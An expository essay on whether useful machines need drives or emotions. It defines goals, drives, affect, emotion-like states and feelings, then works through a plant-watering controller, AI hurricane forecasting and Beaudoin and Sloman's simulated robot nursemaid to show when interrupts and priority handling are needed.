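# Do Useful Machines Need Drives or Emotions? What Different Tasks Require, from Watering Plants to Childcare

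## Goals, drives, emotions and feelings in a machine

Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics, psychology and the philosophy of mind disagree about whether a useful machine needs drives or emotions. Some think a machine without them could never cope on its own. Moss (2016) gives the usual argument in *Genes, affect, and reason*, which is that something like affect has to filter what a robot perceives, because a robot that assessed every option by reasoning alone would have too many to get through. Others think that goals and good control are enough. The debate is decades old and gained a new subject in 2026, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts inside one of the company's language models and showed that these change what the model does.

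Part of the trouble is that "useful" covers too many jobs. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that whether an AI should have emotion depends on its goals and on where people use it. That seems right, but most of the work remains, because someone still has to examine each job.

Watering a houseplant and looking after a small child are at opposite ends of the range of tasks considered here. A device that waters a houseplant has a moisture sensor, a small pump and a rule that runs the pump when the soil is dry. Nobody who has looked at the circuit thinks the device needs to care about the plant. A machine in sole charge of a two-year-old for an afternoon may have to work out whether a child who has gone quiet in the next room is asleep or has found the cleaning products, while a pan is on the stove and its own battery is low. Many people feel strongly that nothing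 incapable of caring should have this job. It is less clear whether the job requires caring or whether parents would simply like whoever does it to care. Answering that question requires terms that don't already assume an answer.

### Five terms

A goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour serves to bring about, whoever chose it. The watering device's goal is moist soil, which its owner chose, and nothing in the circuit has to represent that goal. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, the philosopher Sloman (2004) points out that goals in simple mechanisms exist only implicitly, in the states of the interacting parts, while more sophisticated systems keep explicit, lasting records of them. The child-minding machine would need explicit goals so that, for example, it still serves lunch after dealing with a nosebleed.

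A drive is a standing internal source of goals that grows stronger when the system itself lacks or needs something, as hunger does. Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, describes drives as graded urgency arising from unmet needs. By this definition the watering device has no drive, because it responds to the plant's need rather than its own. Arbib and Fellous, in *Emotions* (2004), describe a robot that did have drives, a six-legged machine modelled on the praying mantis whose controller used hunger to motivate prey-catching and a sex drive to motivate mating. Breazeal (1998), in *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions*, built more social drives into a robot to regulate its interaction with a human, with the robot as infant and the human as caretaker. The *Artificial Emotion* survey nevertheless lists homeostatic drives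 as absent from AI. This is probably due in part to a difference in definition, since the survey's entry covers need states that produce self-preserving behaviour, while Breazeal's drives served the interaction.

Affect is the broad class of internal states that evaluate things as good or bad, including preferences, moods and emotions. A delivery robot whose route planner adds a small penalty for every metre travelled has affect in this very thin sense, since it has a standing preference for saving effort. Sloman argues that a general preference for saving effort and the fear produced by a stampeding herd can both be called "affect", but that they differ too much (the preference is more or less permanent, while the fear passes) for both to be called emotions.

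An emotion-like state is an internal state that evaluates a situation and, while it lasts, changes many other processes, such as attention, priorities and action. A home robot would have such a state if, after detecting a toddler at the top of the stairs, it spent the next half minute with its cleaning stopped, its cameras on the child, its arm slowed and a greater readiness to call a parent. Merely naming a variable "fear" is not enough, as Borotschnig points out. His definition is stricter than this one because it also requires a memory of past episodes, tagged with how they went, that feeds into the state.

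A feeling is the conscious experience that may or may not accompany an emotion-like state. There are candidates for machines that have feelings, but none that researchers in the field agree on.

Arguments about goals, drives, emotions and feelings in machines mostly go wrong by switching from one of these terms to another. One such argument is that intelligent machines need emotions because they must prefer some outcomes to others to act sensibly. Sloman replies that this claim is vacuous if "emotion" covers all goals and preferences, and false if it means the disruptive states in which people get "emotional", since those states often get in the way of sensible decisions. The watering device pursues a goal without wanting anything for itself, so having goals doesn't imply having drives.

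Assuming that emotion involves feeling can lead people either to deny that machines have emotions or to credit them with feelings. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, examines what he calls the naïve argument: emotions require a capacity to feel, machines cannot feel, and therefore machines cannot have emotions. He separates how an emotion feels, what the body does, and the judgement or attitude involved. He argues that the judgement is the essential part of anger, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could be angry, though he excludes rage because he thinks it does require a feeling. Whether or not this account of anger is right, the naïve argument gives no support for its first premise. People also see a robot's sad face and infer sadness. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) warns that this is a category error and instead uses the term "emotion-related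 competencies" for abilities such as adjusting tone to suit a user's situation.

### What makes a state emotion-like

Sloman also offers a positive account, which is the most useful one for a designer because it mentions only processes. On his account, a system is in an emotional state when a process that monitors for urgent matters acquires a tendency to abort, redirect or modulate other processes. His model case is an "alarm", a fast, pattern-driven mechanism that takes inputs from many parts of the system, sends outputs to many parts, and can reorganise the whole system very quickly. Because it has to be fast, it is also relatively stupid. The definition requires only a tendency, so it covers grief and jealousy even while they lie dormant, which they can do for days until a reminder turns up or competing concerns subside.

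On this account, the emotion lies in what one process is disposed to do to the others, so nobody can find it by looking for a component labelled "emotion".

Taken alone, though, the definition is quite broad. It covers a watchdog timer, the circuit that restarts a computer when its software stops responding, because the timer monitors one process and aborts it, but I doubt anyone would call that panic.

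Biologists face the same problem with insects. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, 2026) lists features that separate emotions from reflexes: the state outlasts its trigger, scales with it, has a positive or negative tone, carries over to similar stimuli, engages the whole organism, arises automatically, and can inform others. The paper describes an experiment in which Gibson and colleagues passed a shadow over fruit flies and measured their speed, hopping and freezing. The flies' responses grew with exposure and persisted, and after repeated shadows the flies also left their food. A watchdog timer, by contrast, fires fully or not at all, and its response does not persist.

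In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) apply a similar standard to AI. They say an emotion must involve interpreting a situation in context and reorganising processing in response, as fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They criticise Anthropic's study *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) credit Claude Sonnet 4.5 with "functional emotions". The term refers to patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion and produced by internal representations of emotion concepts. Goldenberg and Gross accept that these representations alter the model's output but deny that this is enough for emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence concerns emotion concepts more than complete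 artificial emotions. The disagreement is less about the measurements than about what should count as a functional emotion.

Arbib and Fellous add a distinction that a designer should make early. Emotion can serve communication and social coordination, or it can organise the system's own behaviour through action selection, attention and learning. A scream serves communication, since everyone nearby reacts even though it carries almost no information about the cause of the alarm. The two roles evolved together in animals, but a machine can easily have one without the other. The robot Kismet could show an emotional state through its face, gaze and voice, but we can't infer from such a display how a robot chooses its actions. Many robots will have no human audience at all, and an internal state can reorder their priorities without being displayed.

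For the organising role, Arbib and Fellous suggest that a robot group its strategies into a few modes, pick a mode first and then choose a strategy within it. This is generally more efficient than searching through every strategy, but it can go badly wrong if the robot commits to a mode too quickly and excludes the best response. They compare motivation to the biases that favour one mode, and emotion to the way those biases interact with slower, more careful computation. A child-minding machine could fail by rushing into "rescue" mode when the child is only playing, or by repeatedly checking what to do while she climbs the bookcase.

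### Three meanings of "need"

People who say that machines need emotions may mean that a task cannot be done without an emotion-like state, that a machine does it better with one, or that such a state will arise as a by-product of whatever mechanism does the task. Each claim requires different evidence.

The claim that a task strictly requires emotion-like states is the easiest to refute. Sloman notes that a single example establishes that something can occur, so one machine that does the task without such a state is enough. The watering device is an example for watering plants. No number of successful robots with emotion-like states could prove the claim, because they would show only that such states are compatible with success.

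The claim that an "emotion" module benefits a machine needs to be tested by comparison, ideally by ablation, which means removing one component of a system to see what it contributed. If removing the module also removes the system's only means of ranking goals, the experiment shows that ranking goals helps, but not that emotion adds any further benefit.

In 1981 Sloman and Monica Croucher argued that robots with limited resources in fast-changing surroundings would need mechanisms that inevitably make emotional states possible, because one process must be able to interrupt another. Many readers took this to mean that intelligence requires emotions, but Sloman objects that a by-product of a necessary mechanism is not itself necessary. He makes the same objection to the neurologist Antonio Damasio's argument that reason needs emotion, since two abilities can depend on the same mechanism without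 depending on each other.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to represent emotions because this helps it predict what people in its training text will say and do, even if its developers never intended it. They also raise the possibility that further training adapts these representations to guide the model's behaviour as an assistant, in which case a by-product of learning to predict text could become useful.

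### Function and feeling

None of this evidence settles whether a machine feels anything. Animal researchers have long faced the same problem. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* treats conscious feeling as one component of emotion, alongside changes in heart rate, attention, posture and the urge to flee, and these components can operate partly independently. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* holds that researchers can infer affective states in other species but have no reliable access to what the animals feel. Baciadonna and colleagues set consciousness aside for now, but say that this does not rule out feeling in insects. Sofroniew and colleagues say that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience.

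*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) makes a serious case for the opposing view, arguing that affect is felt by its very nature, so that its good or bad quality "just is" subjective. The agent in the paper chooses by ranking its own homeostatic needs against the opportunities it meets and expects to meet. If this view is correct, a designer who builds the right function also creates the feeling. But the agent's behaviour cannot show whether it is correct, because someone who accepts that the function and the feeling are identical would expect the same choices from the program as someone who rejects this.

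Borotschnig describes a controller in which needs and remembered episodes bias what the system does. It leaves out features that major theories connect with conscious access, such as a shared workspace open to every subsystem and representations of the system's own internal states. The design is meant to keep the control benefits of these biases while removing several of the suspected routes to consciousness, though he does not claim that the result is certainly unconscious. He also warns that people may become attached to a machine that feels nothing, or fail to notice that a machine has feelings.

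### The designer's questions

For someone with a particular machine to build or judge, the following order keeps the cheap answers first.

1. Is there one quantity to hold? If the machine can measure it and change it, a set point (the value the controller tries to hold) and a feedback rule may be all the job takes.
2. Do goals compete? Once two can be urgent at the same moment, something has to decide which may interrupt the other.
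3. Can the machine work out its options in the time available? If it can't, it needs a way to cut them down, and Damasio's claim becomes relevant.
4. Must the machine maintain itself? Arbib and Fellous observe that robot designers normally assume a reliable power supply and leave reproduction to factories, which removes much of what drives do for animals. A machine that nobody will come to recharge is another matter.
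5. Can it hurt someone? Then it needs harm judgement, which means recognising that someone may be hurt, weighing how badly and how likely, and letting that decide what to do. Whether this takes anything emotion-like is a separate question.
6. Must it comfort someone? Emotional expression may then be part of the job, and the designer has to consider what the display will lead that person to believe.
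7. Does it run on a language model? Emotion-like states may then be present already, whether or not anyone wanted them, and the designer has to find out what they do.

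## Holding one quantity steady: the watering device

In the watering device, a probe measures how wet the soil is, a small controller compares the reading with numbers the owner has chosen, and a pump moves water from a tank to the pot. The probe then measures the newly wetted soil, so the result of each action affects the next, an arrangement engineers call feedback control.

The controller needs a rule with only four steps:

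1. Read the moisture.
2. If it is below 20% water by volume, switch the pump on.
3. If it is above 30%, switch the pump off.
4. If it is anywhere in between, leave the pump as it is.

Suppose the pot holds 5 litres of soil. At 20% the soil contains 1 litre of water and at 30% it contains 1.5 litres, so each cycle adds 0.5 litres. A pump that delivers 1 litre a minute does this in 30 seconds. If the soil loses 0.1 litres a day to the plant and the air, it dries from 30% to 20% in five days, and the pump runs for a little over half an hour a year.

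### Why two thresholds

The pump would start and stop too often if it simply ran whenever the soil was drier than a single threshold, say 25%, because real readings wobble. If they wobble by half a percentage point either way and the soil dries by only two points a day, the true value spends hours so close to 25% that one reading falls below it and the next above it, switching the pump on and off. With one reading a second, each start adds about 17 millilitres of water, which raises the moisture by only a third of a percentage point, so the soil stays near the threshold. The pump therefore replaces each day's loss in about six one-second bursts, and a controller that takes readings more often will switch it more often still. This is hard on the motor, and such small amounts of water may never reach the roots.

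The two thresholds are ten points apart, so a half-point fluctuation can't cross the gap between them. Once the pump starts, it stops only after adding about half a litre of water. The drawback is that the moisture drifts up and down across the whole gap. For a plant that needs steadier moisture, the owner could narrow the gap to four points, and the pump would then run for 12 seconds every two days.

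The same design is familiar from home heating. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", describes a thermostat that turns the heat on one degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off one degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. (McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, had a philosophical use for this thermostat, which comes up below.)

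Two thresholds don't help with delay. Suppose water takes two minutes to soak down to the probe. The soil has had enough after 30 seconds, but the probe detects this two minutes late, and by then the pump has delivered 2.5 litres, five times the intended amount. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) illustrate the general problem in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* with a machine that steers towards a moving light. Each overshoot causes a stronger correction the other way, and the swings grow until the machine misses the light altogether. They compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The watering device can't take water out again, so its overshoot would leave the soil soggy for a long time. The remedy is to pump for five seconds, wait a few minutes for the water to sink in, and measure again.

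### A loose wire

Now suppose the probe comes unplugged and the controller reads 0%. Following its rule exactly, the controller starts the pump because the reading is below 20%, and never stops it because the reading never reaches 30%. A ten-litre tank empties in ten minutes, and most of the water ends up on the floor.

The solution is a time limit. A normal cycle takes 30 seconds of pumping, so the controller can stop after 60 seconds whatever the probe reads, which limits the water pumped to one litre. It can also check whether the reading has risen by a few points after the water has had time to soak in. If it hasn't, the controller should sound an alarm and keep the pump off until someone comes to look, because trying again every few minutes would still flood the room, only more slowly. The same check catches an empty tank, a kinked tube and a dead pump, since in each case the soil gets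 no wetter after the controller switches the pump on.

The time limit doesn't catch a probe that sticks at 27%, because the pump then never starts and the plant dies without an alarm. The owner knows that the device should water about every five days, so a second alarm after ten days without pumping would cover this fault.

McCarthy had a fault of this kind at home. The upstairs of his house was too hot, and he considered whether the upstairs thermostat or the one on the furnace had the wrong temperature. Both had the right temperature, but a stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. He concluded that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. The household adapted by turning everything off until the whole house had cooled and then letting both floors warm up together. McCarthy points out that the heating system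 could physically have done the same.

A fear of flooding would not have helped the watering device. In a home robot, fear could change many processes at once, but this device has only a pump, which the time limit already stops. Fear would also need a trigger. When the probe reads 0%, the controller's only evidence indicates drought, so a fearful version with the same probe would also keep pumping. The controller needs more information, such as a count of seconds or a float switch in the saucer, and with that it needs only one more comparison to stop the pump.

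A designer could build something a bit more like a mood. After a flood alarm, the device might water in half-sized bursts for a month, because a plug that has come loose once may come loose again. This could be sensible, but it is one stored number that changes one behaviour, and calling it anxiety wouldn't help anyone choose the number.

### What such controllers save

There is good evidence that controllers of roughly this kind are useful. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates that American homes use nearly 8 billion gallons (30 billion litres) of water a day outdoors, mainly on landscaping, and that evaporation, wind and runoff waste as much as half of it (*WaterSense Specification for Soil Moisture-Based Irrigation Controllers Supporting Statement*, 2021). Unlike the pot device, the controllers sold for lawns follow a watering schedule and use a probe to override it when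 the ground is already moist (EPA, 2022).

The longest test among these sources, *5+ Years of Testing Smart Irrigation Controllers in Single Family Homes* (Cárdenas and Dukes, 2018), followed 167 households in Orange County, Florida, for 62 months. Homes with soil-moisture controllers used 30% less irrigation water than comparison homes without a smart controller, and 43% less when the researchers also chose settings to suit the site and gave the household a five-minute tutorial. Controllers that estimated the soil's needs from the weather saved less, 19% without the extra help and 32% with it. The grass was equally good in every group.

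Cárdenas and Dukes chose these households because they watered far too much. The comparison homes also overwatered, so the percentages are fair for that group, but a more careful household has less water to save. Savings were much higher in an earlier University of Florida test, where three of the four sensors saved between 69% and 92% (UF/IFAS, *Soil-moisture Sensors May Produce Big Water Savings for Homeowners, UF Study Shows*, 2007). Buyers can probably expect savings closer to those in the long trial, and the tutorial is worth taking. The extra 13 points came from people adjusting the device to the garden, while the type of mechanism inside it stayed the same.

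### Does the device want moist soil?

Rosenblueth and his co-authors would have said that the device has a purpose. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition. They concede that this is vague, and go on to define a narrower class, "teleological" behaviour, which is controlled by the remaining distance from the goal through negative feedback. A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies, but a clock doesn't, even though somebody built it for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed at any final condition.

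Under this distinction, a watering timer is like a clock, and the device with the probe is like a torpedo. A timer that ran the pump for 30 seconds every five days would deliver the same half litre as the device, and in an ordinary month nobody could tell the two apart. In a heatwave, the device would start its next cycle sooner, while the timer would keep to its schedule and the plant would wilt.

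According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of a wartime attempt by Wiener and Bigelow to build a machine that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, and it became central to the founding of cybernetics, a new field that studied complex systems. By design, the paper considers only what goes into an object and what comes out, so its notion of purpose is easy to test but does not address wanting.

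McCarthy went further and ascribed three beliefs to a thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about anything else, such as the weather or its own beliefs. McCarthy thinks it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict or repair the machine. He admits that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke.

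McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has beliefs provoked the philosopher John Searle. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle calls it his favourite among exaggerated claims for the digital computer, and recounts asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and getting the three beliefs in reply. Searle is mostly expressing disbelief rather than making an argument. A better objection is that the three beliefs don't quite determine what the heating does. Between the two thresholds, the room is "OK" whether the furnace is on or off, and which it is depends on which threshold the temperature last reached. Control with two thresholds relies on that part of the state, but the three beliefs omit it.

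The best-known name for this way of talking is the "intentional stance", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who takes this stance towards a system assumes that it has beliefs and desires, works out what it ought to do given those, and predicts that it will do it. The alternatives are to predict its behaviour from physics or from what the designer meant each part to do. McCarthy notes that a 1971 paper by Dennett gives reasons very similar to his own for ascribing mental qualities to machines, though he thinks Dennett credits chess programs with too much. In McCarthy's view, the programs of the time had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general.

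The standard objection is that talk of beliefs and wants is only convenient. In the loose-wire case, one person explains the flood by saying that the device believed the soil was bone dry and wanted it moist. Another says that the stored reading was 0, which is less than 20, so the controller kept the pump on. Both explanations predict the same flood, and the device would have behaved identically if nobody had ever used the first. For a machine this simple, the objection seems correct to me. McCarthy's best reply is that one set of beliefs covers every possible thermostat, however it measures the temperature, whereas each model needs its own description of the mechanism. That is a real advantage, but a small one when the mechanism can be described in a few sentences. He says himself that ascribing mental qualities is easiest for machines of known structure and most useful for those whose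 structure is very incompletely known.

The device needs only its probe, comparison and pump to water the plant, whether or not it has wants. If it does have a want, in the thin sense that McCarthy allows, those are enough to give it one. Although McCarthy was liberal about ascribing beliefs to machines, he thought that human-like motivational structures such as love and hate "will not be required for intelligent behavior". He offered this as an opinion, remarking that human motivation seems to have many accidental features, and left the arguments for another occasion.

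### Potted plants with emotions

The watering device has no emotions, but in 2026 Vekić, Salah and Akdag at Utrecht University simulated them for potted plants. In *Emotional Plants*, they fitted the pots with sensors for soil moisture, light, temperature, humidity and shock, and had a language model speak for the plant. Software turned the readings into short messages to the model, which replied in character. When the soil was dry, for example, the message was that the plant should probably get some water.

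The team tested six versions. Kevin, the baseline, had no emotional processing. The other five kept running scores for pleasure, arousal and dominance, which faded over time and were fed back into the model's instructions. Trixie updated the scores before composing a reply, Katya updated them afterwards, and Alex did both. Luka added longer-lasting emotional episodes, and Ian added those and a long-term memory tagged with emotions. The team played the same recorded good and bad days to all six and collected 3,443 responses.

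Katya's emotional state swung the most. When the agents were told that the air was warm and damp enough for fungus, Katya's reply was about heavy air and creeping growth, while Alex's was about airflow around the roots. The versions that updated the score twice were steadier and returned to normal sooner after a bad day. So the emotions regulated how the agents talked and gave them an internal state to report.

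They did not water anything. The message for a watering event reads "someone just watered me", and none of the tools that the agents could call operates a pump. Vekić and colleagues found that all six versions, Kevin included, kept the core content of the monitoring task. The simplest emotional version took 3.58 seconds to respond on average and Kevin took 1.92, an increase of 87%. The benefit in steadiness is also mostly a comparison of emotional agents with one another, because Kevin had no emotional score that could swing. If the aim is a plant that people enjoy talking to, or a test bed for emotional reporting, the layers may well be worth their cost. They add nothing to keeping the soil moist. (Whether the language model underneath has emotion-like states of its own is a separate and less clear matter.)

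### A hard task without drives

Emotions might start to matter when a task is much harder than watering a plant. Hurricane forecasting is a good test of this idea because it is one of the hardest kinds of prediction.

Google DeepMind's model, WeatherNext Cyclones, starts from two recent snapshots of the world's weather, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. It then treats its prediction as the newest snapshot and repeats the step until it has covered 15 days. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the developers trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and on records of nearly 5,000 storms. Each forecast takes about a minute, and the system now produces 1,000 slightly different ones for each storm. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

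Others have found much the same. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau and Renard (2026) compared a DeepMind model of this type with the leading European physics-based system. DeepMind's model forecast location better for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated, but they still saw weaknesses in its forecasts of intensity and in how widely its predictions spread. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Meszaros (2026) reported that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models initially predicted it would move towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

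Nothing in the weather model resembles a drive. The supplement to the Nature paper by Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, lists all the model's inputs and outputs. The inputs are temperature, humidity, wind and pressure, the shape of the land, the time of day and the time of year. The outputs are the weather six hours later and the position, strength and size of any cyclone. None of these describes the system's own power supply, condition or survival, so it has no need of its own that could grow more pressing as a forecast proceeds.

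The model even handles doubt without anything like a feeling of doubt. Alet and colleagues score its forecasts of a storm's position with the formula

$$E\lVert x-y\rVert-\tfrac{1}{2}E\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where *y* is where the storm actually went, *x* and *x′* are two positions drawn at random from the forecasts, and *E* means the average. Lower is better. The first part penalises forecasts for being far from the truth, and the second gives some credit for their being far from one another. In the long run, the best score goes to a set of forecasts whose spread matches the real uncertainty. A forecaster who bluffs does worse, and so does one who hedges everything. Someone might reply that a model whose training favours accuracy has thereby acquired a desire for accuracy. But in that sense the watering device desires 30%, and it was the developers and the owner who did the choosing.

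A stronger reply is that the model only produces maps, and people act on them. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP story, quotes Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center, who warns that individual models can "wildly flip their tracks or intensity projections" from one run to the next. Human specialists decide which models suit a given storm, blend them, and check them against live data from aircraft and satellites. People still set the goals and worry about who lives on the coast.

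This is a fair point. The hurricane model shows that difficulty alone creates no need for drives or emotions, but not that a machine could do without them if it had to choose its own actions in a difficult world. The watering device does act, but it has only one thing to do.

### When the job outgrows the design

Two thresholds can stop being enough even with a single plant. The leaves may turn yellow while soil moisture stays at the intended 25%. Moisture is then no longer a good proxy for what the owner cares about, and adjusting the thresholds won't help. The device may also have to act before a shortage begins. If the tank holds 2 litres and the plant uses 0.1 litres a day, the water lasts 20 days. An owner leaving for 30 days needs a device that starts rationing on the first day, when the soil is still moist and the thresholds would still allow normal watering.

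Adding a second plant to the same tank is a more basic change. Two copies of the device can share the tank for months without trouble. But suppose the tank is down to its last half litre and both pots read 19%. Each controller correctly switches on its pump, and each plant gets half the water it needs. That may be fine for two ferns. But if one pot holds a cactus and the other a seedling that will die by morning without a full watering, something has to compare the two needs and hold one pump back, and neither controller can do that.

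## Handling several urgent goals in limited time

A controller that waters two plants from one tank has to compare their needs, but it can do so slowly. Soil dries over days, so a controller that checks both pots every hour and waters the seedling first will not be too late. The problem is harder when a deadline leaves the machine less time than it needs to decide what to do.

*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) is the classic treatment of this problem. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer programs lacked the emotions and many simultaneous motives that people have. Much of Simon's answer is about how much a program can do without emotion.

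### When a queue is enough

Simon starts from a serial processor, one that does only a few things at a time, and he thought the human brain worked roughly like this. Such a processor can serve many goals by queuing them and finishing one before starting the next. It needs rules for stopping, or the first goal would occupy it forever. Under Simon's four rules, it stops when it has reached the goal, reached something good enough, run out of time, or tried its methods and failed. A household robot with these rules would vacuum until the floor was clean enough, move on to the laundry, and give up on a wine stain after a few attempts.

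One activity can also serve several motives. Simon's example is a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats legally purchased roast beef with a knife and fork. Satisfying hunger is only one of the conditions he is trying to meet. A program can also check a list of conditions. Simon concludes that none of this requires a special mechanism for emotion.

Queuing works if the goals together take up a small part of the available time and each goal arises early enough. Suppose a robot may need 20 minutes to finish its current job and 5 more to reach its charger. If the goal of recharging arises with 30 minutes of power left, the robot can safely finish its job first.

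Some emergencies arise without warning, as when a toddler reaches the top of the stairs. Simon says the processor needs an interrupt system for such cases. A noticing process must run more or less continuously alongside the main work and be able to make the processor set that work aside, either for good or until the emergency is over. He thinks the triggers in people are sudden events such as loud noises, bodily needs that are close to critical, and associations in memory that arouse anxiety.

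Simon then identifies this mechanism with emotion. A sudden, intense stimulus interrupts what a person is doing, arouses the body and leads the person to report a feeling. Simon takes the evidence to show that the interruption in the brain causes the arousal. He admits that the theory probably doesn't cover everything people call emotion, such as the intense response some people have to music.

The case for interrupts is very strong because it depends only on how long things take. The case for identifying them with emotion is weaker. A phone that pauses a song when someone calls and resumes it afterwards has both parts of Simon's system, and few people would say it has an emotion. Simon has evidence that interruptions have much wider effects in people, but a machine does not need those effects to handle deadlines.

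He also observes that interruptions become rarer with practice. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, but eventually learns to balance and talk at once. Similarly, if the same event keeps interrupting a robot, its designer should probably make the robot's ordinary program allow for that event.

### Emotion as a by-product

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, predict emotions in robots but do not recommend them. On their account, emotions come from interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. Fulfilling or violating one motive, even in imagination, can disturb the processes that serve the others. A robot that can drop its work for an emergency can also be distracted by other things.

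In a 1990 post to the newsgroup comp.ai, Sloman credited the key idea to Simon. He added that feeling an emotion would require extra self-monitoring mechanisms, and that the full range of human emotions, including nausea, would require a body or a simulation of one. But he thought an almost bodiless intelligence could be excited about a mathematical discovery and then disappointed when it failed.

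*Analysis of a model of emotions* cites the 1981 paper for the view that a machine with needs and limited power in a difficult world "would also have to be emotional in order to survive", but Sloman rejects that reading.

### The robot nursemaid

Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, turned these ideas into a detailed specification. They describe a simulated nursery in which robot babies wander among play areas. Gates, fences and walls stand between the areas, and ditches run around the outside. A baby can die by falling into a ditch or running out of battery. Babies can also fall ill, and in a crowded area some become "thugs" that hit the others until isolated.

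Robot nannies patrol the nursery. Most can carry only one baby. They can see through fences but not walls, and they can't communicate with one another. Their batteries run down faster when they are carrying something, and moving a nanny with a dead battery takes two ordinary nannies or one strong one. An infirmary heals babies only while a nanny is present, and it works more slowly with more than three patients.

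The nursemaid is a stationary machine outside the nursery. It receives signals from the nannies and sends back commands, such as to fetch a baby or take it to the recharging point. It is more intelligent than the nannies but can't deal with every signal. Its job is to keep as many babies as possible safe and well.

Each signal contains a description of the problem, the sender's identity and an intensity number, which the sender calculates using a simple rule. For a baby near a ditch, the intensity rises as the baby gets closer to the ditch. For a thug, it depends on how many babies are in the area.

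Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish several things that the word "priority" tends to blur, including importance and urgency. Importance is how much a goal matters, either in itself or as a means to something else. Urgency is how delay affects the goal. At 4:45, someone who wants to catch the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes before that becomes impossible, while a student whose essay is late gradually loses marks, at five points a day. A goal can have one without the other. For example, catching the five o'clock train is urgent but hardly matters if another leaves ten minutes later.

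Insistence is a quick, rough estimate of a goal's importance and urgency. A filter compares each new goal's insistence with a threshold to determine whether the nursemaid considers the goal at all. The threshold rises when the nursemaid is busy with something important and urgent, so that lesser goals don't interrupt.

The nursemaid doesn't have time to weigh every signal properly. A full assessment covers importance, urgency, cost and opportunity, and Beaudoin and Sloman doubt that it always produces a single ranking. A person's health and friendships, for example, have no common unit. A filter that made a full assessment of every signal would use up the attention it is meant to protect, so the nursemaid's filter has to be crude and will sometimes be wrong.

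In their example, an area contains four babies, one more than is safe, and the nursemaid sends itself a signal of intensity 3. A nanny then reports a baby with a low battery, which produces a signal of intensity 4. The nursemaid has one baby moved out of the crowded area and starts on the battery problem. It is interrupted by a signal of intensity 5 when it infers that an older baby is out of view. It asks every nanny for a report on its area, sets itself a reminder to start a search if the baby doesn't turn up, and goes back to the battery problem. When the reminder comes due, the baby is still missing, so the nursemaid sends a nanny to the only section it hasn't monitored. Meanwhile, another baby's battery has run low, and the nursemaid isn't paying attention to it.

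The interruption here is brief because the nursemaid can save a half-finished plan and return to it, but it also has to check that the plan still makes sense. If the baby it was about to rescue has wandered away from the ditch, or has died, the nursemaid should drop the goal and any actions that served only that goal.

This design was a proposal, and Beaudoin was still writing the program. The proposal describes what a machine has to do when it has several urgent goals and limited time, but it includes no measurements of how well the design does this.

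### Ten seconds from the ditch

Some invented timings show what an interrupt contributes. Suppose the nursemaid takes 4 seconds to assess a signal and a nanny takes 3 seconds to reach a baby and pick it up. The nursemaid has just begun to assess a low battery, and a report of crowding is next in the queue. A nanny now signals that a baby is 10 seconds from a ditch. If the signal waits *w* seconds before the nursemaid starts on it, the baby survives only if

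$$w + 4 + 3 \le 10$$

so the signal can wait for 3 seconds at most.

| Rule for choosing the next signal | Wait | Nanny picks up the baby after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 8 s | 15 s | 5 seconds too late |
| Most urgent next, without interrupting | 4 s | 11 s | 1 second too late |
| Interrupt for the most urgent | 0 s | 7 s | 3 seconds to spare |

Sorting the queue by urgency is simpler than interrupting the current job, but it saves the baby only if the current assessment has 3 seconds or less left to run. If the ditch signal arrives at a random moment, that happens three times in four. If the nursemaid were working through a 30-second plan to spread the babies out, the chance would be only one in ten. The longer the jobs, the more a machine needs to be able to interrupt them. In this example, interrupting delays the answers to the battery and crowding problems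 by only 4 seconds each.

Skipping the assessment would be faster still. Beaudoin and Sloman allow very intense signals to bypass normal processing. They also allow a nursemaid in a hurry to send a few commands that get a nanny moving before the plan is complete.

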